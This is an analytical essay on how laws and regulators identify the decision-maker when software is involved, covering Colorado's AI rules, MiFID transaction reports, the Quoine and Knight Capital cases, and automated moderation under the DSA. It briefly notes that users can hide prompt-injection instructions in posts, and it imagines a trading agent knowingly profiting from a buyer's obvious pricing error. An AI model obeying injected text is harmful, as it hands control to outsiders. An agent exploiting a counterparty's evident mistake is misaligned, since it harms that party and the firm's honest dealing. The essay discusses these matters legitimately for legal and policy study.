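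Whether the agent materially influenced a closure depends on what counts as trivial. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions for comment. Under the first, an output is trivial only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. Under the second, it can also be trivial if independent factors played a much larger role. If a clerk read the agent's proposal, then studied the customer's whole file and agreed, the proposal would probably still count as a material influence under the first definition, but perhaps not under the second.

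Both versions also presume material influence if an output such as a score or recommendation is about the person concerned, the decision-maker sees it before or while deciding, and the outcome is consistent with it. The presumption also covers software that screens what the decision-maker sees, so the bank could not avoid it by hiding the agent's scores from the clerk while letting the agent choose which records to show.

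The bank could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the clerk recorded an independent judgment before seeing the proposal. Under the first version, it could also point to a documented and consistently applied cutoff, such as a minimum grade average for students. But a fraud score cutoff of 0.9 would be poor evidence of independence because software produced the score.

It makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever can collect the evidence. The bank can have the clerk record a judgment before seeing the advice, and the customer can't. It is therefore reasonable to presume influence from agreement unless the bank shows otherwise, though this may seem unfair because careful reviewers also agree with good advice.

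If the closure is covered, the bank has 30 days to give the customer a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. The draft rules would also require the bank to describe the role of any human reviewers and give specific reasons, and would not accept "internal standards or policies" as a reason. The customer could then request a review by someone with training and authority who considers the primary evidence and doesn't default to the software's output. The bank has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute sets no minimum time for it. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and civil liability law mostly governs compensation for harm.

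CCIA objects that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. It wants a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. Authority would then be the only test, and Cigna's doctors would pass it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption than the one in a revised draft of October 6. EPIC, a privacy organization, joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

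The law may not start on time. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, to replace an earlier AI law that never took effect. The AI developer xAI had sued over the earlier law in April, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the US Justice Department intervened to support the challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the starting date unless the lawsuit delays it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still treated January 1 as companies' compliance deadline.

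### The account closure under each test

We can compare the tests by assuming that each covers the account closure. We also assume that an outside company supplies the agent and keeps the agent's workings secret, and that the clerk approves 97% of the agent's proposals. The clerk may be approving them by habit, or may be reading every file and rejecting only the proposals that are wrong.

| Test | Clerk who clicks by habit | Clerk who reads every file | What the test protects |
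|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | The agent's proposal is a decision | Arguably the same, since closure still nearly always follows | Access to an explanation |
| Pintarich, majority | Nobody has decided to close this account | The clerk has decided | Agencies, from being bound by conclusions that no official reached |
| Pintarich, dissent | The organization has decided | The organization has decided | People who rely on what an agency sends them |
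| UK | The decision is solely automated | The decision is not solely automated | The chance of human judgment |
| California | The software has replaced human decision-making | It has not | The chance of human judgment |
| Colorado | The software materially influenced the decision | The law presumes the same unless the organization shows otherwise | Notice, reasons and a second look |

The UK and California tests depend most on how the clerk works. They are good tests of whether a customer received human judgment, but someone has to find out what the clerk did. The SCHUFA test is easier to apply because outsiders can see the pattern of outcomes, but a careful clerk's approvals may count as a formality under it.

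If the clerk clicks out of habit, the Australian majority's test and Mele's definition both lead to the odd result that the account is closed without a decision. Pintarich lost under this test because his case depended on there being a decision. But the test could help a customer in a dispute with a public agency, who might argue that without a decision the agency never validly used its power to close the account.

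These verdicts can all be correct, because each law attaches a different consequence to the word "decision". A court could order the outside company to explain its agent's proposal and also hold that the clerk's review was meaningful. This fits the view that which step counts as the decision depends on why someone is asking, though here legislators and judges have already chosen the purpose.

None of the tests counts the choice of 0.9 as the decision about this customer. Colorado's draft rules come closest to revealing that choice, because they would require an organization to disclose any factor that led to an automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. But under the retailer's "may" rule, a high score doesn't automatically lead to closure. The customer would learn that the score was 0.93 but might never learn that the threshold was 0.9.

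## Who makes the decision in automated trading?

Financial regulators require companies to name the person or program that made a decision, which none of those laws does. An investment firm in the EU must report its trades in shares, bonds and many other investments by the end of the next working day. If the firm itself chose the investment, the report must identify the person or algorithm that made the choice.

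*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) set out these reports, which firms have filed since January 2018. Regulators want them so they know where to start asking questions. The stated reason is that people or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse", such as insider dealing or price manipulation.

Two fields in each report record who made the decisions about a trade. "Investment decision within firm" identifies who chose to buy or sell the investment, and "Execution within firm" identifies who chose how to trade it, for example on which exchange or through which broker. Each field can hold a person's national identifier, such as a passport number, or a code the firm has assigned to an algorithm. Choosing how to trade can involve a good deal of discretion.

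Suppose an investment firm has authority to choose its clients' investments. Its AI agent proposes buying 100,000 shares in an airline, and a trader approves. A second program splits the order into small pieces and sends them to several exchanges. The second program's code goes in the execution field, but the investment-decision field could plausibly hold either the trader's identifier or the agent's code.

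### ESMA's answers to difficult cases

ESMA's *Transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation under MiFID II* (2016) is the EU markets regulator's guide to filling in transaction reports. Its examples imply an account of what counts as a decision.

| Situation | Who decides, according to ESMA |
|---|---|
| A client buys shares that the firm recommended | The client |
| A lawyer with power of attorney places the order | The lawyer |
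| The firm chooses investments under a client's general authorization | A person or algorithm in the firm |
| The firm trades on its own account, even if a client started the trade | A person or algorithm in the firm |
| A dead client's estate sells shares | The dead client |
| A company repays part of a bond early, as the bond's terms allow | Nobody makes a new investment decision |
| A firm buys shares in bulk for clients' savings plans | Somebody makes a new decision, although the purchase follows a plan |

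The first row is based on a flat rule that "recommendations and advice do not constitute investment decisions". If an app suggests one share each morning and the customer buys it by tapping a button, the customer is the decider. The investment-decision field stays empty even if 97% of customers tap the button without reading anything. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the score counted as a decision because lenders nearly always followed it.

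A firm can apply ESMA's rule to millions of trades without studying anyone's state of mind. But a regulator who suspected the app of pushing up a share's price would find only customers in these fields, and would have to discover by other means that they had all taken the same advice.

The rule for a firm trading on its own account has a different basis: ESMA deems such a firm to have made an investment decision because it puts its own money at risk. If the app's owner sells the customer shares that it already holds, its report must name someone or something in the firm as a decider. If it only passes the order to an exchange, it leaves that field empty, even though the customer tapped the same button.

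The last two rows concern whether following a plan involves a new decision. Bratman's account of planning suggests that it often doesn't, and ESMA mostly agrees. If a contract says that a loan will shrink by a fixed amount every quarter, nobody decides anything when it shrinks. But if shareholders in a takeover can choose between cash and new shares, they make a new decision when they choose, and the firm must report the result.

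ESMA treats a firm's bulk purchases for savings plans differently from the shrinking loan, even though the client agreed to the purchases long before, because "some decision is taken at the point in time of the acquisition". It does not say what the decision is. Presumably the plan leaves open matters such as when during the day to buy and how to combine the clients' orders. If so, ESMA is applying something like the discretion test. An employee who signs up to buy shares on fixed dates, by contrast, has already made the only choice available. The regulation excludes small purchases of this kind if the employee decides at least ten business days before the trade.

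Treating the dead client as the decision-maker is harder to explain. No test of deciding would pick someone who cannot know about the sale, so this is probably a convention for completing the form.

### The UK rules for 2028

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, inherited this system when the UK left the EU. In August 2026 it published a replacement, *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime*, which takes effect on April 3, 2028. UK firms spend an estimated £493 million a year on these reports. To save them more than £100 million of that, the FCA cut the number of fields from 65 to 52, but it kept both fields that name a decision-maker.

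The detailed rules are in a separate legal text, the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026). When more than one person or algorithm makes an investment decision, the firm must work out which of them took "primary responsibility", using criteria it has set itself. Under the accompanying guidance, the person named should have "a level of practical involvement in the decisions". Senior managers with little involvement in individual trades may be unsuitable.

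This guidance rules out naming one director as the decider for every trade as a convenient fiction. It would also usually rule out whoever set the investment firm's trading policy, the counterpart of the retailer's head of policy. That leaves the trader and the agent as possible deciders.

The trader would probably qualify, since clicking on each proposal is involvement at the level of individual trades. But the guidance has no test for whether the trader reads the proposals. A firm could write criteria under which human approval always carries primary responsibility, and then name a trader who approves 300 purchases a day by habit. The wording of the rules encourages this a little. For execution, the criteria must identify a "person or algorithm", but for investment decisions they must identify "the person", even if an algorithm took part. The difference may just be loose drafting.

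A regulator could improve matters by asking for both the criteria and evidence of what the trader does. If the trader has rejected none of the last 5,000 proposals, including a few bad ones that the firm planted, it would be more accurate to enter the agent's code.

The new rules are sometimes stricter about identifying software than about identifying people. Exchanges file reports on behalf of some firms that have no reporting duty of their own, many of them foreign. The FCA concluded that collecting personal details about these firms' traders was error-prone and might be discouraging the firms from using UK markets. From 2028, an exchange can enter a code meaning that a human made the decision, without identifying the person, but it must still identify any algorithm that made the decision.

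The FCA has also mostly stopped asking whether an investor makes a new decision during corporate events such as takeovers. Most of these events will be exempt from reporting whether or not the investor has a choice. The question still applies to changes in the size of a derivative contract, where the guidance repeats ESMA's view that a change made under preset terms involves no new decision.

### What identifies a language-model trader?

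A firm that names an algorithm must give it an identifier that is "unique for each set of code or trading strategy". The firm must use that identifier consistently for the algorithm or version and never reuse it for another. The UK took this wording from the EU regulation, which officials drafted in 2016 with conventional trading programs in mind. The provisions on these fields don't mention language models, but ESMA reads "algorithm" as any system that automatically executes transactions without human intervention, which is broad enough to include an AI agent that trades by itself.

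Suppose an investment firm lets an agent trade. On Monday, the agent's standing instructions are to buy shares in undervalued utility companies and hold them for years. On Wednesday, a portfolio manager changes the instructions to follow short-term price trends. The surrounding program is the same, but the agent has a new trading strategy and should presumably get a new identifier. If the manager had only corrected a spelling mistake, the agent should keep the old one. It is less clear whether the agent needs a new identifier if the manager adds "be more careful this week".

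The agent may also change its approach without new instructions. It might read that a government plans to cap electricity prices, conclude that utilities are no longer cheap, and begin selling them. Conventional algorithms react to news as well, but an engineer can usually point to the rule that produced the reaction, whereas the agent may have worked out part of its strategy that morning. If adapting to new consequences is a mark of deciding, the agent is more plausibly a decider than the conventional algorithm, but a regulator can learn less from its identifier about why it traded.

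An identifier can be too broad or too narrow. If the firm kept one identifier for the agent for three years, a regulator investigating manipulation would see trades from dozens of strategies mixed together. If it issued a new one after every edit, a manipulative pattern might be spread across forty identifiers, with a few innocent-looking trades under each. As a workable compromise, the firm could issue a new identifier when it changes the model or the instructions about what to trade and why, and keep dated copies of all the other instructions.

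The firm may also have bought its model from an outside developer. ESMA (2020) addressed a similar case, in which a firm trades through another company's execution algorithm. It said the firm should report its own person or algorithm "primarily responsible for using" the outside algorithm, not the other company's code, even if the other company has no reporting duty. ESMA was discussing only the execution field, but the same reasoning would suit investment decisions, because the firm chose the instructions, the tools and the spending limits, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which shares its customers trade.

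### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

A report that names an algorithm shows a regulator where to look, but not what the firm behind the algorithm knew or intended. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered that question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it. Both were market makers, which means they continually posted offers to buy and sell so that other customers could find someone to trade with. In April 2017, one ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin. The trouble developed over six days:

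1. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its own market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped posting offers. It had been responsible for about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange.
2. By April 19, few offers were left. Judging by the strange prices that remained, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.
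3. B2C2's program normally began its calculations from other traders' offers. Finding too few, it used a fallback price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had written into it. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one ether.
4. The two sets of software made 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. The customers received about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, and were charged about 3,093 bitcoin, more than they had.

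Quoine's chief technical officer found out the next day and canceled the trades. B2C2 sued, pointing to a term in Quoine's contract that made filled orders "irreversible".

Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. A contract can be void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. Quoine therefore had to show what B2C2 knew when the trades took place, although nobody at B2C2 was aware of them at the time.

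Four of the five judges considered what Boonen knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so these judges traced its offers to his reasons for programming them. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that an offer at 10 bitcoin "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he meant to profit from that mistake.

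The Court of Appeal considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the software until the contracts were formed. The trial judge had considered only what he knew when he wrote it, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out. The longer period is better because a programmer might write an innocent program, notice a month later that it was about to exploit someone's error, and leave it running to collect the money.

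The evidence favored Boonen. He had included the fallback mainly to keep the program working when the market was empty and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had first set it at "a very high number", then reduced it to 50 and finally to 10, and he didn't think anyone was likely to accept it. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought this was an odd thing to do for someone who had planned what happened.

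Quoine would probably have lost on this point anyway, because the majority held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of their contracts. So the discussion of Boonen's knowledge is somewhat less important to the result, though it is the part of the judgment that matters most for other automated systems.

On this approach, Boonen made the relevant human choice at the policy-setting layer, when he decided what his program would charge if it had no prices to work from. The majority judged the trades by that earlier decision, although he never decided to sell 309 ether to these two customers.

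Quoine wanted the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the trades and to ask what they would have agreed. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen a way of doing business in which nobody reviewed a deal before it became binding, and they hadn't bargained for a right to review one.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought it was hopeless to look for someone who knew about the mistake when it occurred, because nobody could have known. Instead, he asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades at the time. He also believed that a court could consider whether a party tried to keep a windfall after discovering the mistake.

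He quoted a Canadian judge's example of a typist who accidentally leaves an agreed clause out of a contract. Nobody intends any harm when the contract is typed, but it would be wrong for the side that benefits to reply, in effect, "Well, too bad". The majority's approach leaves out a comparable decision in this case. Whatever Boonen foresaw when he chose the fallback price, people at B2C2 later knew exactly what had happened and insisted on being paid.

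Under Mance's approach, it is hard to decide which trades to reverse. Everyone can recognize a mistake at 250 times the market price, but traders who lose money at twice the market price would also want their trades reversed. Reversing trades can also upset later ones. Before Quoine canceled these trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. The majority's approach is more predictable, and it left responsibility with Quoine, whose forgotten update had started the dispute.

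### If the software is not deterministic

The majority said that determinism was significant to its reasoning. Language models usually aren't deterministic, so a court might be reluctant to apply the ruling to one that trades.

The majority's approach requires that somebody could foresee the kind of offer the software would make, but it doesn't require the software to be deterministic. A program that chose at random between 9 and 10 bitcoin would not be deterministic, yet its programmer would know everything that mattered about it. Engineers can make a language model much more repeatable by having it always choose the most probable next word, but they still wouldn't know what price it would ask in an empty market.

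Suppose the investment firm's agent sees an order to buy shares at 250 times their usual price. It writes in its working notes that the buyer has almost certainly made an error, then sells. No engineer at the firm foresaw this, and nobody was watching. If only the engineers' knowledge counts, the firm didn't know about the mistake and can keep the money.

The majority recognized a version of this problem. It quoted two commentators who warned that traders could otherwise use algorithms to escape the law of mistake altogether, a result the commentators said "cannot be correct". Looking to the programmer solved the problem for software like Boonen's, but not for the agent. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* asks whose mental state is relevant when no human takes part as the contract forms.

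Part of the ruling would still help, because the majority referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. If an employee read the agent's notes and let the sale proceed, that employee's knowledge would count. Deliberately avoiding the notes might count too, because Singapore law treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. But a firm that in good faith had nobody on duty would be safe, which gives firms little reason to supervise their agents.

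A court could go further and treat the agent's notes as the firm's own knowledge. This is attractive when the notes are as plain as in the example, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acted, and firms might respond by keeping no notes. Mance's question avoids this difficulty because judges can ask what honest people at the firm would have thought on seeing the trade, whether a fixed script or a language model made it. That seems the better test for software whose offers nobody can predict, at least when prices are extreme.

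### Knight Capital

The software in *Quoine* worked as designed, apart from one program that couldn't read prices. At Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, the damage came from a program that nobody meant to run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight used software to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One function, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the software. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even when the customer's order was complete.

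In July 2012, Knight prepared to join a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a kind of on-off switch) that had once activated it. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the company's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still activated Power Peg. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

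Before the market opened on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

In the 45 minutes after trading began at 9:30, Knight's software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Staff could see that something was wrong but had no procedure for dealing with it. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control blocked new orders once the account exceeded it. Knight lost more than $460 million.

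The but-for test would pick out the technician, since copying one more file would have prevented the loss, but it would equally pick out the engineers who moved the counter in 2005 and those who reused the flag in 2012. The SEC faulted the company. Under a rule on market access, brokers must have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders over preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. The SEC found that Knight's controls and software deployment procedures were inadequate. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

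This seems right, because any company with enough technicians will eventually have one who misses a server, and it should have safeguards that keep that mistake from causing a $460 million loss. The Singapore judges asked what the programmer knew, but that question would have been little use here, because whoever wrote Power Peg could hardly have foreseen what others would do to it years later.

The market access rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year, and the SEC found Knight's certification inadequate. The FCA, however, considers a remote senior manager, such as a chief executive, a poor choice to name as the decider for a trade. The two positions are compatible because a person can be responsible for having a working limit without having chosen any of the trades it should have stopped.

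European reports would still have required a name or a code. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't have. Because Knight held these positions on its own account, ESMA's rule would treat it as having made an investment decision about each one.

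## Who makes the decision in content moderation?

Social media platforms also report individual decisions to European authorities, but their reports state how automated each decision was, while trading reports give a name or a code. The European Commission collects the platforms' reports in a public database under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.8 billion reports from 367 platforms over six months. Platforms labeled 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

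The label "automated" can describe only the last few steps of a removal, because people always make some of the choices that lead up to it.

### From a written rule to a removed photo

Suppose a user posts a photo of an injured protester, and a platform takes it down for glorifying violence. A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. A policy team writes a rule against content that glorifies violence.
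2. Other staff turn the rule into guidelines for labelers, who sort example posts into allowed and forbidden. Engineers train a classifier on the results. *Case as Judge* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of moderation system, describes this as the traditional method.
3. The classifier gives the photo a score, which estimates the probability that it breaks the rule.
4. The platform removes the photo if the score reaches a threshold.
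5. A reviewer may look at the photo before or after the removal.
6. The user may appeal.

The rule, the guidelines and the threshold all belong to the policy-setting layer, but a different group of people may set each one. The rule doesn't mention injured protesters, so whoever writes the labeling guidelines may be the first to decide whether it covers them, just as the designers of the Dutch student-grant system decided what the travel-expenses rules meant.

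Someone also chooses what information the classifier receives. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model receives a task instruction, the policy and the post, and returns a probability of violation that is compared with a threshold. The sample input also includes the account's name, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The same photo could therefore get different scores when different people post it.

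### Thresholds as policy

In a hypothetical example, a platform's classifier scores a million posts a day. The platform removes those that score 0.9 or more and leaves the rest up, and its reviewers see only the removals that users appeal. Of the posts left up, 10,000 a day score between 0.7 and 0.9. Of these, 8,000 break the rules and 2,000 don't.

When a manager lowers the threshold to 0.7, the software starts removing all 10,000 posts. Of the 2,000 users who did nothing wrong, 200 appeal. The reviewers restore their posts and reject any appeals from the rule-breakers. The manager has still changed 9,800 outcomes a day. The policy's wording and the classifier's scores stay the same. The reviewers judge each appeal as they did before, so an audit of their work would find only a longer queue.

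The manager now treats removing an innocent post as about 2.3 times as bad as leaving a harmful one up, down from nine times, by the arithmetic behind the retailer's threshold. The manager may have a good reason for the change, such as a surge in violent videos, but weighing one mistake against the other is a policy choice even if the company regards it as a technical setting.

After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its software removes violent images, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, according to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta launched in 2020 to review its moderation. PBS reported that Meta had still not restored the old thresholds by December 11.

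Meta's software removed an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike on or near al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, which showed dead and injured people, including children. The Verge Today (2023) reported that software also rejected the user's appeal, without any human review. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board blamed "insufficient human oversight of automated moderation" (quoted in JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts*, 2023).

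To prove that the lower threshold caused this removal, an investigator would have to show that the video's score fell between the old threshold and the new one. But no reviewer can have made the decision. Whoever lowered the thresholds accepted more mistaken removals in exchange for fewer violent posts, and whoever let software handle the appeal gave up a good chance to catch one of those mistakes.

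The Board made no recommendations in the case, but it made three in an earlier one, in which the software repeated a person's mistake.

### A mistaken entry in an image bank

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that Meta's software looks for across its platforms.

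Meta's software converts each banked image into a string of data called a hash and compares other images with it. Depending on how Meta has set up the bank, the software might delete a matching post, add a warning screen, or leave it alone. Some banks check only new uploads and others also scan old posts, as this one presumably did.

Meta said that a human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organizations. Two reviewers were supposed to agree on each image in this kind of bank. The software then removed identical cartoons across the platform. Meta would not let the Board publish the number of removals, but 215 users appealed and 210 of them won. The user in this case lost when Meta's reviewers upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta later said that this decision was also a mistake.

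Meta's reviewers found the cartoon acceptable 210 times. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank. The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team, but nobody had removed the image a month later, when the Board raised the case.

For a user who wants to know why the cartoon disappeared, the decision that best explains it was putting the cartoon in the bank. None of these removals would have happened otherwise, and that act settled what the matching software would do. Unlike a reviewer who bans a single post, a reviewer who banks an image makes a rule about every copy of it, possibly without thinking of it as a rule. It is as if the retailer's clerk could change the 0.9 threshold by clicking "approve".

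Any company with thousands of reviewers should expect one of them to add the wrong picture to the bank, but leaving it there after the company's own staff had repeatedly overruled the entry is harder to excuse. Under Du and Chen's rule about omissions, the failure to answer the alert would be a cause of the later removals if answering it was somebody's job. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had notified the people who could re-review the image.

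The Board told Meta to do three things:

1. Review banked images again when many users appeal and many of the appeals succeed.
2. Limit the time between flagging an image for this review and removing it from the bank.
3. Publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed to the first recommendation in part. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals until someone has looked at it again. In response to the second, it said it would work towards time limits for every bank, but that the limits would differ between banks. It declined the third, arguing that error rates for a single component would mislead people because a later step may correct the error.

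That argument is reasonable for a pipeline whose later steps send corrections back to earlier ones. In this case, the appeals corrected individual removals, but the bank kept causing new ones. A published error rate might have drawn attention to the problem sooner.

### What platforms must declare

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a "statement of reasons". Article 24(5) requires the platform to submit a copy, without personal data, for the public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields platforms must fill in, two of which concern automation. *Automated detection* can be "yes" or "no", and *Automated decision* can be "fully automated", "partially automated" or "not automated".

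The Colombian cartoon shows how hard it can be to choose a label. "Fully automated" seems right for the removal of the user's copy, because software did it without any human involvement. "Partially automated" is also defensible as a description of the pipeline, because a person had already judged the same image.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyzed all 630.27 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the totals in the platforms' own transparency reports for the same period. This table shows five of the eight platforms.

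| Platform | Statements | Labels in the database | The platform's own report, or other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated | A fairly similar share |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% detected without automation, then decided partly by automation | Very high levels of full automation |
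| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all without any automation | Nearly all decided on the day of posting, which the researchers find implausible |

TikTok and Pinterest filed almost the same number of statements and labeled them in almost opposite ways. People at Pinterest probably did not find more than 900,000 offending posts a day one by one. A person may judge an image once, and software may then restrict every copy, including old ones. That would fit the finding that the median Pinterest post in the data was 372 days old when the platform acted on it. If so, Pinterest's labels describe the original judgment, and another platform with the same process could truthfully label the restriction of each copy fully automated.

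YouTube's advertising data is better evidence that the labels depend on who fills them in. The database and YouTube's own report contain nearly the same number of removals that YouTube made on its own initiative under its advertising rules, about 49 million and 48 million. They are presumably mostly the same removals, yet the two sources differ greatly on how many involved automation. Trujillo and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether the cause was a reporting error, a different reading of the law, or something else. They recommend clearer definitions of full, partial and no automation.

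The problem has existed since the database began. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covered 353.12 million statements from the same eight platforms over the database's first 100 days, from September 25, 2023, to January 2, 2024. Trujillo and colleagues recount that, at the time, X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of full automation in their own reports but not in the database.

Some removals never reach the database. X submits statements only about illegal content that someone has reported to it. Its own report lists another 20.87 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, and none of these has a statement. The Commission's 43% therefore covers only what platforms chose to enter, and using it to compare platforms would be unwise.

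Even perfectly consistent labels would leave out most of what a user needs to find the deciding step. The two flags are the same whether the threshold was 0.9 or 0.7, and "not automated" could describe a decision by a reviewer who accepts whatever the software suggests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the database doesn't contain the moderated posts either.

Platforms could fill some of these gaps in the required "facts and circumstances" field, which holds up to 5,000 characters. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found mostly templates in about 131 million statements from November 2023. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for accounts and one for content ("This content was determined to violate terms of use"). In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok gave one short sentence, saying only that the decision followed an investigation TikTok began on its own initiative.

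*Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the current form of the database against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve, and found no field that would let anyone derive the decision again. It does not call this a defect, because the database exists for transparency on a huge scale and must exclude personal data. The statement the user receives may contain more.

### When the policy text is the instruction

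A platform that uses a language model can put its policy directly into the model's prompt, the text the model receives with each post, without labeling guidelines or training data. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how this changes the work of the people who write policies and the people who put them into practice. They used to have separate jobs and often worked together very little, but now they have to collaborate closely because the policy document is also the software's instructions.

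Suppose the prompt tells the model to remove posts that "praise violence", and an editor changes this to "praise or excuse violence". The model might now remove a comment that a victim "had it coming", which it would have left up five minutes earlier. To make the same change with a traditional classifier, the platform would probably have had to write new guidelines, collect new labels and retrain the classifier, which gave several people a chance to object. The editor's formal authority may be the same under both systems, but a single edit to the prompt immediately affects every post the model reads.

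An edit can also change outcomes unintentionally. *Case as Judge* reports that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter the result for the same post. It cites earlier research showing that language models are sensitive to a prompt's format, its length, and the position of relevant information within it. An employee who turns a paragraph into bullet points could therefore cause some posts to be removed. Under the but-for test, the new layout caused those removals, but on Mele's account nobody decided on them.

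Platforms can check for this before they publish an edit by running the old and new prompts on the same sample of posts and counting how many results change. They would also need to run the old prompt twice to see how many results change by chance. A platform that skipped this check would have approved a new policy without knowing what it was.

Text from people other than the platform's rule-writers can also affect the decision. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a general-purpose model should follow a platform's moderation rules only where they fit with higher-priority instructions, such as those from the model's developer. The developer therefore also sets policy, though it may know nothing about the platform. Users can try to influence the result too, by hiding instructions to the model inside a post, which is called prompt injection. The paper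 concludes that putting rules in a prompt is not stable enough by itself, and that platforms need thorough evaluations as well.

*Case as Judge* proposes replacing the prompt with precedents. Its software stores past cases with their labels, and each case that is similar enough to a new post counts as one vote. No language model classifies the post afterwards. To change the policy, staff relabel the precedents. This should keep accidents of wording from affecting outcomes, but it brings back a weakness of Meta's image bank. A mislabeled case would keep counting until somebody corrected it, although other precedents could outvote it.

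### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was introducing more advanced AI systems for moderation. By June, it said that AI was doing half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for specific content formats by the end of the year, which is different from replacing 90% of review staff, as Hutchinson's headline puts it.

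In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts the employees' complaints that the software missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

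Both accounts could be accurate, because an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse. A model that misapplies a rule may also make the same mistake on every similar post. If a hundred reviewers misread the rule in different ways, their errors are scattered, and a user who appeals will probably reach someone who reads it correctly.

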